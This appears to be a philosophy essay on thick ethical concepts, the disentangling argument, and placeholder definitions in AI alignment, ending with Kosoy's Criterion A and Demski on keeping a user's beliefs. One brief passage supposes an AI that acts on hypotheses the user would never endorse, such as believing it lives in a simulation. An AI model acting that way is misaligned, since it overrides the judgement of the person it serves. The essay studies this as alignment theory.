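# Evaluative placeholders in formal alignment definitions and the disentangling argument

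## Thick concepts, the disentangling argument and formal definitions

Some formal definitions in AI alignment research, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people want, leave human values unspecified. For instance, a researcher who wants to define "harm" writes down a structure of actions, outcomes and comparisons between outcomes, and uses a function to represent whatever the people affected care about. This is usually a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. The researcher leaves the function unspecified, and the user, a survey or a learning algorithm has to supply it later. The unspecified function is called an evaluative placeholder, and the rest of the definition is the fixed part.

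Moral philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether ordinary evaluative words can be divided in a similar way. One side relies on the disentangling argument, which concludes that concepts such as cruelty and courage do not split into a value-free description and an evaluation. The philosophers who developed the argument were writing about moral language and did not discuss formal definitions. Applying it to them requires care because the two divisions differ.

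### Thin and thick concepts

Good, bad, right, wrong and ought are thin concepts. Calling an action wrong evaluates it but says almost nothing about what it was like, since it could have been a theft, a lie or a failure to turn up. Thick concepts, such as cruel, courageous, selfish, tactful and kind, both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with selfishness. Calling an act selfish normally marks it as bad in some way, but a bad act is selfish only if the agent also put herself ahead of others to some degree. Thick concepts are common outside morals too. For example, "gullible" evaluates a thinker, "banal" a work of art and "shrewd" a plan.

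Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He called the application of these concepts both world-guided and action-guiding. The facts control whether a thick concept applies, so people who have learned it can agree about new cases and can also be wrong about them. When it applies, somebody often has a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. To accuse someone of infidelity is to evaluate the situation and give reasons for certain actions, but the accuser has to withdraw the accusation if the accused never broke any agreement.

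The word "descriptive" is hard to define. The Stanford entry expresses doubt that a neutral definition is available and uses a list instead, an idea it takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. "Square", "gold", "wombat" and "unequal in income" go on the descriptive side, "good" and "ought" go on the other, and a word like "honest" may be borderline. Below, a description counts as value-free if it uses only words from the descriptive side.

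### Description with a flag on it

R. M. Hare gave what Williams considered the clearest account of how a thick concept might split. On Hare's view, a thick term combines a description with an all-purpose prescription. Someone who applies the term to an act says that the act has a certain character and that one ought not to do acts of that character. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes a similar schema to Hare and Charles Stevenson, in which "This is X" means that the thing has the purely descriptive qualities A, B, C and so on, and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them.

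Allan Gibbard's example of the Kumi, a tribe with the thick concept "gopa", shows the order of events on this picture. As Croom retells it in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* (2010), a Kumi observer sees someone kill a member of another group in the face of danger, concludes that the act is gopa, and then glories in it. Before he starts glorying, the description has already settled whether the concept applies.

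Williams put the commitment in terms of a thick term's input and output: "All the input into its use is descriptive", and the evaluation is all output. If so, then for any thick term someone could coin a value-free term with the same extension, meaning one that applies to exactly the same cases but carries no approval or disapproval. Most of the argument is about whether such a term could exist.

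Nearly everyone accepts that a selfish act must involve some priority for oneself, which is a value-free necessary condition. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 for a value-free sufficient condition for rudeness, that whatever causes offence by indicating lack of respect is rude. The disentangling argument allows such partial matches. It rules out only a value-free description that is both necessary and sufficient, and so fits every case and no others.

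### The disentangling argument

John McDowell set out the argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). His target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs that could be true. Reduced to its premises, it runs:

1. If a thick concept is a value-free description plus an evaluation, an outsider could master its extension, and so predict how a community would apply it to new cases, without trying to make sense of the concerns behind its use.
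2. No outsider could do this.
3. Therefore a thick concept is not a value-free description plus an evaluation.

The first premise follows from the picture of the flag. If the description alone determines which acts count as courageous, a person who has the description can sort the acts "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration", as McDowell puts it in a passage Croom quotes.

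Croom supports the second premise with examples. Suppose "courageous" applies to acts of strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man trying to read in a hospital room full of crying babies could, with great determination, slap each of them into silence. He fits the description, but nobody would call him courageous. We could add that the act must not be too foolish or too degrading to others, but deciding how much is too much requires an evaluation. Stephan Burton made a similar point about the aesthetic concept "delicate", noting that most small, pale, fragile things are bland rather than delicate.

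These cases show that short descriptions fail. Premise 2 requires that every description fail, however long, and the cases do not show this, because a defender of Hare can always propose adding another clause. The Stanford entry, drawing on Margaret Little, observes that people would struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of cruelty. Repeated failure of this kind is evidence against a value-free equivalent, though it falls well short of proof.

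Williams's own version claims less. He thought that how people "go on" from one application of a concept to the next depends on the interest the concept serves, and that nobody should assume a descriptive equivalent will be available. Scanlon is similarly cautious, saying only that there is no reason to believe in such an equivalent. One may still exist, but anyone whose theory needs a value-free equivalent has to produce it or give grounds for expecting it.

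Williams also held that an insightful observer, such as an anthropologist, can learn to anticipate how a community uses a concept without sharing its values, but she must grasp in imagination what the concept is for. Premise 2 therefore concerns a person who stands outside the values altogether, so someone who merely disagrees with them is not a counterexample. Whether a system that learns from a community's speech and behaviour is an outsider in McDowell's sense is a separate question.

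Williams's example of invented school slang shows what a successful split would look like. The pupils call one of the school's buildings "Weeds", and only members of the school may use the word. A visitor cannot properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can say that Smith, a pupil, spoke truly in saying so, because he has another name for the building. Both visitor and pupils can "factor out" what makes the statement true from what makes it appropriate for a particular person to say. With a thick concept F, the visitor has no second name. He can speak intelligently of "what they call F", but that phrase relies on the locals' term, so it gives him no independent way to identify the cases F applies to.

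### Shapelessness

One explanation for why the outsider would fail is shapelessness, meaning that the cases under an evaluative concept share no pattern that can be stated in value-free terms. On this view, cruel acts resemble one another in being cruel, but no value-free feature belongs to all cruel acts and only to them, so an outsider would have no such feature to extrapolate from.

Shapelessness is a stronger claim than that "cruel" has no value-free synonym. The concepts water and H₂O have the same extension, although neither contains the other, and chemists had to discover the match by investigation. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, McDowell's argument rules out even this kind of value-free equivalent for cruelty, since an outsider who found it by research could use it to predict the community's verdicts.

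Hare denied premise 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reconstructs his reply with the word "chaste". A speaker can mute the word's approval by putting it in scare quotes or using a certain tone of voice. This leaves a purely descriptive concept, which the entry calls "des-chaste". An outsider who had this concept could compare new cases with old ones and extend the word correctly. An obvious worry is that people can acquire des-chaste only by starting from "chaste", in which case they are not outsiders. The entry answers that there may be some other way to acquire it. That is true, but showing that another way is possible falls well short of giving an example of someone who acquired the concept that way.

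McDowell's followers reply that the similarities between old and new cases are themselves evaluative, which restates the shapelessness thesis. The two sides are stuck here because the usual argument for shapelessness is that it explains why premise 2 is true, and this will not persuade a philosopher who thinks premise 2 is false.

Even if one grants both premises, the disentangling argument works only against views on which a thick concept has a value-free equivalent. It leaves room for views on which the evaluation helps to fix the extension, such as those Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defend. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the suggestion that "chaste" combines some description with moral goodness, where goodness is a real property that some acts have and others lack. Someone with no grasp of goodness could not then master the extension of "chaste", just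 as premise 2 requires, but the concept would still have two parts. Philosophers such as Williams, who hold that thick concepts are fusions with no parts to separate, therefore need more than the disentangling argument to show it.

### A formal definition with a placeholder

Here is a deliberately simple definition of harm:

Action *a* harms person P if and only if *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o\**).

In this formula, *o* is the outcome of the action, *o\** is the outcome under the default, and *u* is P's utility function. The default is the course of events that a definition compares with what actually happened. The placeholder is *u*, and the fixed part consists of the two outcomes, the choice of default and the instruction to compare.

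Suppose a neighbour fells a tree that shades P's garden, and the default is that the tree stays. If P rates the shaded garden 8 and the sunny one 3, the felling harms P. If P's ratings are the other way round, it does not, even though the tree, the garden and the neighbour's action are the same.

The general form of such a definition is

C(x) = F(d(x), v).

C(x) is the verdict on whether concept C applies to case x. A fixed rule F computes this verdict from d(x), a value-free description of the case, and v, a separately given set of values. Factoring a concept means treating it this way. In the example, d(x) is the pair of outcomes *o* and *o\**, v is P's utility function, and F returns "yes" when *o* has lower utility than *o\**. The formula is not Williams's or McDowell's, but it allows a comparison with the view they criticize.

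On Hare's picture, the verdict is a function of the description alone, C(x) = G(d(x)), and the evaluation is added after G is applied. In a factored definition, the values are an input to the verdict. An outsider who can describe every garden in the street but doesn't know what the residents prefer cannot say which tree fellings are harmful. Premise 2 is therefore true of this concept of harm, yet the concept still factors. Even if McDowell's argument is sound, that alone does not refute placeholder definitions.

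That result is limited, because "worse for P than the default" is close to thin, and the ease of factoring it is no evidence that cruelty would factor too. One can also factor any concept trivially by letting v be a complete list of a community's verdicts on described cases and F the instruction to look up the answer. The formula then holds for every case on the list. But v now contains the extension of the concept to be computed, much as the visitor's "what they call F" contains the locals' term, and the list gives no guidance on cases outside it. Factoring is interesting only if one can state v without using C and if F gives correct answers in new cases.

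So the question whether values "separate" from structure runs together at least three claims:

1. The extension of the concept depends on values.
2. The values can be supplied separately, without using the concept itself.
3. The fixed part can be chosen before the values are known.

The disentangling argument supports the first claim for anyone who accepts premise 2. If nobody can work out what "cruel" applies to without grasping the concerns behind the word, those concerns partly determine its extension. A placeholder definition is consistent with the first claim, since changing v can change the verdict.

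The second claim fails if the only way to say what a community cares about is to say that it hates cruelty. One could still write a utility function that assigns low values to outcomes in which someone has acted cruelly. But one would need to know which acts are cruel before applying it, so the function could not help define cruelty. Those who believe thick concepts are fusions should expect such cases to be common. Their opponents expect thinner values, such as a plain "good" or a preference between outcomes, to be enough.

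The third claim can fail even when the second holds. In the garden example, P might want sun, and the neighbour might have promised to cut down the tree but left it standing. He has harmed P if the default is that he keeps his word, but nobody if the default is that he does nothing. P's numbers for the two gardens are available in either case, but they don't determine which default to use. That choice seems to depend on how much promises matter. One could move the choice into the placeholder too, but the definition would then specify less.

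The last two claims differ in when the rule F is written. Claim 2 allows someone to study a community's values first and then write an F that suits them. Claim 3 requires a single rule, written in advance, that gives the right verdicts whatever the values turn out to be. Philosophers who analyse "selfish" or "chaste" have rarely needed to separate the two claims, because the people who use those words already have values that can be studied. Someone who writes a placeholder definition, however, writes F before studying the values it will be applied to.

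## How a thick concept can be analysed with an open evaluative part

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, answer the disentangling argument with something close to a placeholder definition. They accept that nobody can work out which acts are courageous, or which distributions are just, without making evaluations, but they deny that this prevents an analysis of courage or justice into thin evaluations and value-free description. An analysis can leave a gap for an unspecified evaluation, and the concept's extension then depends on what fills the gap.

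On their account, McDowell and Williams refuted only the kind of analysis that Hare, Stevenson and the early Simon Blackburn gave, which adds an evaluation to a complete description. Ethnic slurs do fit this analysis. A slur for Germans applies to exactly the people who are German and adds contempt, so an outsider who feels no contempt can still predict its use. But other philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, also hoped to reduce thick concepts to thin ones, and their accounts of the virtues already contained evaluations.

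### A description that names only a type of property

"Good" tells a listener nothing about what makes a thing good, whereas a slur specifies the relevant property completely. Elstein and Hurka's first pattern falls between the two. The description names a general type of property, and an evaluation has to pick out which properties of that type count. Their main example is "just", as people use it of the way goods are shared out. Slightly simplified, the analysis is:

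A distribution is just if and only if it is good and has some properties, of the type distributions have as distributions, that make any distribution with them good.

Suppose two people earn £100 together and one of them did three-quarters of the work. An egalitarian says the just split is £50 each. Her opponent, who thinks people should get what they deserve, says it is £75 and £25. They seem to be arguing about one concept. On the analysis above they are, because it mentions neither equality nor merit, and they disagree about which properties fill the gap. If "just" instead meant a complete description plus approval, she would mean "equal, and good for being so" and he would mean "proportional to merit, and good for being so", and they would be applying two different concepts.

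The description still rules out some uses of the word. Someone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" misuses the word, since helping a stranger is not a distribution. So does someone who calls a split "just" on the grounds that generous people brought it about. However, the boundary of the relevant type of property can be vague. Elstein and Hurka imagine a utilitarian who says that just distributions are the ones that result in the most happiness. They find no settled answer to whether he is misusing the word, because it is unclear whether the effects of a distribution are the right type of property.

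They treat one sense of "selfish" the same way. A selfish act, in this sense, is wrong because of some property to do with bringing about the agent's happiness rather than other people's. A strict impartialist thinks it wrong, and therefore selfish, to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for others. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves to a degree will not call that choice selfish, but she will call it selfish to choose 10 units for oneself over 1,000 for others.

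Allan Gibbard had proposed much the same analysis of the word "lewd" in 1992. On his account, a lewd act goes beyond certain limits on sexual display, and going beyond them warrants "L-censoriousness", his name for a special feeling of shock and censure. Any further grounds for the feeling must concern sexual display. Wife-beating and intellectual arrogance therefore cannot count as lewd, but the analysis leaves open where the limits lie. Elstein and Hurka's pattern replaces the special feeling with the thin concept "wrong".

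Replacing L-censoriousness with "wrong" matters to anyone who wants to supply the values separately. On their reading, L-censoriousness is the feeling that goes with finding something lewd. If people can identify the feeling only in that way, asking a community when it is warranted amounts to asking what the community considers lewd. The problem does not arise with "wrong", since people can say what they think is wrong without having the word "lewd".

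Jonathan Dancy rejected Gibbard's idea that a thick term might have too little descriptive meaning to fix its extension. Any amount of descriptive meaning, he said, is enough to be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part of "lewd" could stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that the descriptive part determines some extension, but not that it must be the thick term's extension. The descriptive part of "just" applies to all distributions and nothing else, so picking out the just ones requires a further judgement about which properties are good-making. Their reply seems right, because Dancy shows only that the descriptive part is a concept, which his opponents can accept as long as it is a different concept from the thick one.

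A placeholder definition built on this pattern would have a different weakness. Its evaluative input would have to specify which features make a distribution good, and anyone who could specify them would effectively already have a theory of distributive justice. The analysis meets the requirement that the values can be stated without the word "just", but those values almost entirely determine what is just. The fixed part only restricts which answers are relevant.

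### An evaluation inside the description

Elstein and Hurka do not think that naming a type of property is enough for virtue words such as "courageous". For these they use an embedded evaluation, a thin evaluation that sits inside the descriptive part of the analysis. The whole concept still carries an evaluation of its own, so the analysis now has three parts. For many cases of courage it says roughly this:

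An act is courageous if and only if it is good, the agent accepts harm or the risk of harm to herself for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, and any act that involves accepting harm or risk in this way is good because of it.

The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because the good of preserving Greek civilization far outweighed the harm of their deaths. A man who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy, because a nickel is worth so little. The man in the hospital room who slaps the crying babies so that he can read is not courageous either, since he risks little himself and what he wants is trivial. When people disagree about value, they will also disagree about courage. If a woman gives up her career to make a purely symbolic protest against her company, people who think symbolic acts matter in themselves may call her courageous, while people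 who think only results matter will call her foolhardy.

Integrity works similarly. It involves sticking to a significantly good goal despite temptation, so someone who keeps building up his beer-mat collection while Nazism rises around him does not show integrity. If a pope resists calls to change church teaching on homosexuality and the ordination of women, people who accept the teaching will think he shows integrity and people who reject it will not, though both are judging the same conduct.

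Cruelty is a harder test, because Hilary Putnam had used it to argue that no such analysis could succeed. He considered "causes deep suffering" as the descriptive part and gave two counterexamples. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop her fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if she never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka exclude the surgeons by requiring that the agent want the pain for its own sake or be indifferent to it. To cover the debaucher, they replace "pain" with "evil". If failing to develop a talent is an evil, or the loss of a great good, his act is cruel.

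The repaired analysis handles both of Putnam's cases, but it seems to count too many acts as cruel. A man who walks off with a stranger's umbrella, indifferent to the stranger, causes a small evil, but few people would call him cruel. One could add that the evil must be serious, and perhaps that the victim must be helpless. Elstein and Hurka describe their analyses as sketches, so one counterexample does not refute the approach. Still, whoever adds the next condition will probably choose it by consulting her own sense of what is cruel, and the disentangling argument began from the suspicion that people have no other way to choose.

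### The nepotism case

Their most exact example is nepotism, which they take to be a vice of proportion. A nepotistic parent prefers her children's happiness to strangers' happiness more strongly than its value, from her own point of view, makes appropriate. Let *c* be the number of times as much she cares about her child's happiness as about a stranger's. Let *r* be the number of times as much her child's happiness is worth from where she stands. Then:

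The parent is nepotistic if and only if *c* > *r*.

A parent might care 20 times as much about her child as about others. Someone who thinks the right ratio is 10 to 1 will call her nepotistic because hers is higher, but someone who thinks it is 30 to 1 will not. These two people agree about how she feels and what nepotism is, and differ only over *r*, the right ratio.

This fits the scheme C(x) = F(d(x), v), though Elstein and Hurka do not write it as a formula. The description d(x) is the number 20, the value v is the ratio *r*, and F is the instruction to compare them. As with the felled tree, an outsider who lacks the value cannot give the verdict.

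One can also ask about *r* without mentioning nepotism, since it bears on how much a parent may leave to her children rather than to charity, and on how large a loss to a stranger she may accept to spare her own child a smaller one. Elstein and Hurka stress this feature of embedded evaluations. McDowell and Williams considered only evaluations of the thing that falls under the thick concept, such as admiration for a courageous act, but an embedded evaluation is of something else. If Greek civilization was good enough to make the Spartans' stand courageous, it was also worth promoting in peacetime, when promoting it took no courage.

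This makes embedded evaluation a better model for a placeholder than the analysis of justice. A table of a community's verdicts on nepotism would be useless for anything else, whereas a value for *r* has consequences elsewhere that people can check against their other opinions. Formal definitions of harm have the same structure, since they compare how good two outcomes are for a person without specifying whether harm itself is good or bad.

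### Whether the thin judgements come first

An opponent could accept these analyses but say that they get the order of explanation backwards. On this view, people must already have a sense of what integrity is to know whether a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity, so they cannot settle whether the goal is good first and then apply the result to integrity. The same goes for courage and benevolence.

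Elstein and Hurka allow that a thick judgement can be evidence for a thin one. If it is benevolent to want other people's good, and benevolent to want their pleasure, it follows that their pleasure is good. But they think the thin judgement explains the thick one, not the reverse. A person's persistence shows integrity because her goal is good. They also find it odd that, on the opposing view, someone might know that a goal is worth dying for and still have no idea whether it is worth sticking to in the face of distractions. On that view, it would also be a coincidence that the Spartans, whose stand was courageous, would have shown integrity by refusing bribes to abandon it. The connection is easy to explain if the same goodness appears in the analyses of both courage and integrity.

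This is a good answer to someone who thinks that each virtue has its own kind of goodness. It is weaker against the more radical view that all thin judgements ultimately derive from thick ones, which Elstein and Hurka set aside in a note because few people defend it. That view is a bigger problem for a placeholder definition. If people can judge a goal good only by seeing it as kind, fair or dignified, then nobody can collect their thin evaluations without relying on the thick concepts that the definition is supposed to explain.

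### Uncodifiability

McDowell also argued that moral judgements are uncodifiable, meaning that no general principles anyone could state will capture them. This is easy to confuse with the disentangling argument, which is about how a thick concept relates to its supposed parts. Uncodifiability is about whether people apply evaluative concepts, thin as much as thick, by following rules that can be stated. If nobody can write down principles for what is kind, presumably nobody can write them down for what is good.

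Elstein and Hurka conclude that uncodifiability alone does not count against their view. Suppose that integrity is a matter of sticking to good goals, and that no statable principles sort good goals from bad ones. Then no statable principles sort acts of integrity from other acts either, so integrity would be uncodifiable even if this analysis of it is correct.

In a formal definition, then, F could be short and exact even if the values it takes as input cannot be summarised. A utility function does not need a tidy formula, since in principle it could assign a number to each outcome separately. Uncodifiability is a problem for anyone who hopes to write the values down by hand, but it does not settle whether a system could learn them from examples.

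Simon Kirchin suggested a more troublesome version to Elstein and Hurka, in which two things cannot be codified. The first is the embedded evaluation of which goals are good. The second is the relation between that evaluation and the concept as a whole. Even someone who knew exactly which goals were good would need further judgement, which no rule captures, to tell which ways of sticking to them amount to integrity.

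Elstein and Hurka answer by combining their two patterns. The description in an analysis of integrity can include an embedded "good" and also leave open how the agent must be related to the good goal. The same is true of benevolence. In a world where the desire to give people pleasure regularly caused them pain, Hastings Rashdall would still call that desire benevolent, because he thought that virtue lies in what a person aims at. Sidgwick would not, because he thought that it lies in what the trait brings about. Similarly, one can ask whether a person of integrity needs a goal that really is good, or only one that she blamelessly believes is good. The ordinary concepts settle neither question, and on the combined analysis people settle them by evaluating. Anyone who claims that still more judgement is necessary needs to argue for it, and Elstein and Hurka know of no such argument.

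They are right that the burden lies with their critics, if the question is what "integrity" means. But the combined analysis creates a difficulty for a definition that someone has to use. With a second uncodifiability, there would be no fixed rule F to write down. Their answer keeps F fixed by adding to what the values must settle. Besides ranking goals, someone must now say which relation to a good goal is itself good, and whether sincere mistakes count. A utility function that assigns numbers to outcomes would not obviously contain those answers.

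### Shapelessness and the search for an irreducible concept

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, agrees that many reductive analyses survive the disentangling argument. She then asks what a philosopher must believe to hold that thick concepts are irreducible, and finds that the requirements are quite demanding.

Such a philosopher first needs shapelessness. Elstein and Hurka accept universalizability, the principle that if certain properties make one thing good, they make anything else with those properties good too. On their view, all just distributions share some property, although the meaning of "just" does not specify it. An outsider might therefore discover it, though this is unlikely. Roberts's irreducible concepts have no such shared property. For example, it can be tactful to leave a conversation without drawing attention to oneself, or to stay and draw attention to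 oneself. Interrupting is impolite, but even that can be tactful if the speaker is about to make a blunder.

But shapelessness is not enough to show that a thick concept is irreducible, because Roberts can write a reductive analysis that includes it. On this analysis, a tactful act is of a certain value-free type and is good because of some properties it has as an act of that type, and those properties share no value-free pattern across cases. The concept is shapeless but still consists of "good" plus description. Defenders of irreducible concepts therefore have to add that the evaluation in "tactful" is not a thin one. To call an act tactful is to evaluate it, but not thereby to call it good to any extent, and a particular tactful act might be good, bad or neither.

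Many readers will find this strange, and Roberts acknowledges that her non-reductivist must explain what makes a concept evaluative if it need not be for or against anything. She suggests starting from the kind of disagreement that people cannot settle by stipulation. She aims to state the position, and says there is no knockdown argument for or against shapelessness.

If the position is correct, it conflicts with the placeholder strategy in several ways, none of which follows from the disentangling argument. On Roberts's characterization, people determine case by case which features make an act tactful, "in a way that cannot be specified in advance", whereas F is an advance specification. A utility function would also be the wrong sort of input, because it records only what is better and worse. The description d(x) becomes difficult to write too, because two acts could share all their own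 value-free features and still differ in tact because of something in their surroundings. Roberts argues that only a description of the entire world is guaranteed to include everything relevant.

Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, argues for shapelessness with an example about chocolate. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it becomes kind if the reason is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder after all, even if it would be unfair to the other children. Since there is always another circumstance to add, any list of value-free features compiled from past cases might fail to cover everything that "kind" applies to.

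The example is effective against a list but less effective against an embedded evaluation, because in every version the kind adult is trying to do what is good for the child. What is good for her changes from version to version, but the analysis already leaves "good" open. Kirchin himself allows that thick concepts might be shapeless only because they contain a shapeless thin element, in which case one could still disentangle them.

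Kirchin also complains that Elstein and Hurka make their analyses look short by writing X, Y and Z in place of the real properties. This is a little unfair, since they claim only that there are some such properties and never promise to list them, but it is a reasonable complaint for someone who wants to use the analysis to classify cases. Another complaint is that some thick concepts are positive in some cases and negative in others. Elegance, for example, improves one poem but ruins another whose subject calls for roughness. To allow for this, the analysis would have to replace "good" with "good or bad or neutral", and Kirchin worries that the evaluation and the description would then be tied together too loosely for anyone to predict how the concept applies. He also doubts that embedding a thin evaluation is enough, because he thinks a person must see the whole concept evaluatively to tell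 which descriptions are relevant. That last point repeats the original disagreement, and the examples of courage and nepotism give some reason to side with Elstein and Hurka.

### Evaluation outside the meaning

Everyone discussed so far assumes that evaluation is part of what thick words mean. Blackburn thinks there are, strictly speaking, no thick concepts, only descriptive ones that people use with an attitude. In his best-known example, which Kirchin retells, a group of slim teenagers come to despise fat people and say "fat" with a sneer. Their use of the word has two parts, the description and the tone.

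The attitude can still affect whom the teenagers apply the word to. In Roberts's report of the case, they may decline to use the sneering word for Pavarotti, who was certainly fat, because they admire him too much. In a 2013 passage that Kirchin quotes, Blackburn says that the description and the evaluation interact. "Pig-headed" describes someone as unwilling to change his mind under pressure and criticizes him for being unduly so, and people disagree about when "unduly" applies. This is close to Elstein and Hurka's account of "selfish", in which the description supplies a scale and the values determine what point on it is too far.

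Blackburn has a moral reason for separating the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept. He thinks that men who call women "cute" are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance or a willingness to be subservient. A critic who separates the response from what prompts it can say what is wrong with responding that way. This would be harder if "cute" were a single fused perception, available only to people brought up to have it.

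In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen gives a different reason for doubting that the evaluation belongs to the meaning. Elstein and Hurka, among others, argue that the value-free part of a thick word's meaning does not fix its extension, so something evaluative must help. Väyrynen replies that the meaning of "tall" does not fix its extension either, yet nobody concludes that "tall" is evaluative. Context sets the standard for how tall is tall enough, so a woman who counts as tall among ballerinas may not among basketball players.

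"Selfish" could work the same way. Its meaning requires a preference for one's own happiness over a greater happiness for others but leaves open how much greater. An impartialist and someone who thinks that people may favour themselves could agree that choosing 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for others is selfish and disagree only about whether it is wrong. Psychologists who study selfish behaviour could choose a threshold that suits their experiment. Väyrynen adds that if an act must be wrong to count as selfish, calling it selfish cannot explain why it is wrong. Elstein and Hurka could reply that the word at least indicates what sort of thing makes the act wrong. That reply has merit, but it gives "because it was selfish" less explanatory force than people usually think it has.

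For some words, context has to supply more than a threshold. How painful a day was depends on how intense the pain was and how long it lasted, but the meaning of "painful" does not specify how to weigh the two. Whether a day of mild, constant pain was more painful than a day with a few sharp attacks may therefore depend on why someone is asking. Väyrynen thinks courage is similar, because judging it involves weighing the value and likelihood of the goal, the size of the danger and the agent's fear. The meaning of "courageous" sets loose limits but leaves most of the weighing to context. For example, it implies that facing grave injury without fear for something barely worthwhile is reckless rather than courageous.

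He also questions the argument from disagreement. Thrasymachus, in Plato's *Republic*, says that justice is whatever suits the ruler, and he despises it. Yet he and the people who praise justice seem to disagree about the same thing. If "just" meant "good because of some property of distributions", his contempt would show that he misunderstood the word. Similarly, a politician who calls for "focused brutality" against terrorists may be wrong, but he doesn't seem to have misunderstood "brutal".

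These arguments concern evaluations of the thing that falls under the concept, such as the claim that a just distribution is good. Väyrynen says he does not dispute embedded evaluations, because people can and must settle whether a goal is good before they ask whether pursuing it was courageous. If he is right, the analysis of nepotism only has to drop the claim that nepotism is bad, and the comparison between *c* and *r* can stay. The first pattern is harder to defend, since the only evaluation it contains is the one he disputes. A designer who wrote a placeholder into a definition of "selfish" might then be asking for the wrong thing, because the missing item could be a threshold that depends on what the classification is for, and a utility function would not contain that threshold.

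### What a correct analysis leaves undecided

A philosopher of language would count it as a merit that these analyses do not settle particular cases. People who know what "just" means still argue about which distributions are just, and an analysis that settled the argument would probably have the meaning wrong. Similarly, *c* > *r* could be a perfect account of nepotism without determining whether the parent who cares 20 times as much is nepotistic. A designer wants a definition that classifies that parent, and this one cannot classify anyone until somebody supplies *r*.

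The philosophical analysis can leave open whether *r* depends on the speaker's values or on which evaluations are true, but anyone supplying *r* faces that question. In a note, Elstein and Hurka distinguish the extension the speaker intends, which depends on her values, from the actual extension, which depends on the true evaluations. If a survey of parents produced an average ratio of 10 to 1, it would show whom those parents are disposed to call nepotistic, but it would show who is nepotistic only if the parents were right. A formal definition that takes a particular person's utility function as its input uses the intended extension, usually without comment.

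A researcher could test the fixed part before anyone knows the correct ratio by asking people what ratio they think is right and then, separately, whether various parents are nepotistic. If the analysis is correct, people who answered 10 should call the parent at 20 nepotistic, and people who answered 30 should not. But suppose nearly everyone calls a minister nepotistic for giving her son a government job, including people whose ratio is well above the strength of her preference for him. Then the analysis has left out something about public office, and no value of *r* will correct it.

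## Defining alignment with the user's utility function left open

Elstein and Hurka's formula for nepotism leaves one number open. A definition of alignment as a whole has to leave open everything a person might care about. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), gives such a definition in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her survey of a programme to build a general mathematical theory of agents. She calls it Criterion A. In symbols:

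An AI is approximately aligned if and only if its policy approximately maximises E_β[*U*].

*U* is the user's utility function, and β is her beliefs, the probabilities she gives to the ways the world might be. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the AI might make. E_β[*U*] is the policy's expected utility, the average of *U* over its possible outcomes, weighted by β.

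Kosoy defends the criterion by considering a user deciding which AI to run. If the user is rational, she will choose the AI that does best by her own utility function and beliefs, which is an AI that meets Criterion A. The argument works for any *U*, whether the user wants to cure malaria or corner the market in copper.

The criterion nearly fits the scheme C(x) = F(d(x), v). The description d(x) covers the AI's policy and its outcome in each possible world, v is *U*, and F is the instruction to average and maximise. The user's beliefs are hard to place because they are neither values nor facts about the AI.

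### Beliefs as a second placeholder

Suppose an AI manages a user's savings and can either buy a field or leave the money in the bank. Buying the field is worth 10 to the user if the council builds a road past it and −10 otherwise. Leaving the money is worth 3 either way.

If she gives the road a probability of 0.7, the field has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is more than 3, so an aligned AI buys it. If she gives the road a probability of 0.6, the field's expected utility is only 2, so an aligned AI does not buy it. The aligned choice changes at a probability of 0.65. Her utility function is the same in both cases, so knowing it is not enough to tell which AI is aligned with her. Criterion A therefore has two placeholders, and only *U* is evaluative.

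Kosoy argues that the AI only has to start from the user's beliefs and can then learn things the user does not know, so it is not limited to what a less well-informed user believes. Suppose the user gives the road a probability of 0.6, and the AI finds a signed contract for it. Suppose she also thinks such a contract is three times as likely to exist if the road is coming as if it is not. Her starting beliefs then imply a new probability of about 0.82. The field is now worth about 6.4, so the AI should buy it, although the user on her own would have left the money in the bank.

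The criterion is more restrictive when the AI knows something from a source that the user's beliefs give no weight. An AI that somehow knew the winning lottery numbers, but had no evidence the user would accept, should not buy the ticket, even though it would win. Few people would choose to run an AI that stakes their savings on reasons they would reject. But the user doesn't have to follow every step herself. In an example of Kosoy's, someone who knows that a chess move came from an exhaustive search can tell that it is a good move without understanding why.

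Kosoy calls the part of the criterion about *U* "axiological alignment" and the part about β "epistemic alignment". She thinks a failure of epistemic alignment could be catastrophic even if the AI has the right utility function. An AI whose starting beliefs are very different from the user's might become convinced of, and act on, a hypothesis the user would never have endorsed, such as that it lives in a simulation run by beings with aims of their own.

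Abram Demski, in *Policy Alignment*, gives another reason for keeping the user's beliefs. A machine that learns a person's values might try to separate her beliefs from her preferences, discard the beliefs and optimise the preferences alone. Demski argues against this, partly because different pairs of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences. For example, the user who buys the field might give the road a probability of 0.7 and have the utilities above. Or she might give the road a probability of 0.5 and care more about money if it is built, so that the field is worth 14 with the road and −6 without it, and the bank is worth 4.2 and 1.8 respectively. In both cases, the field has an expected utility of 4 and the bank 3.

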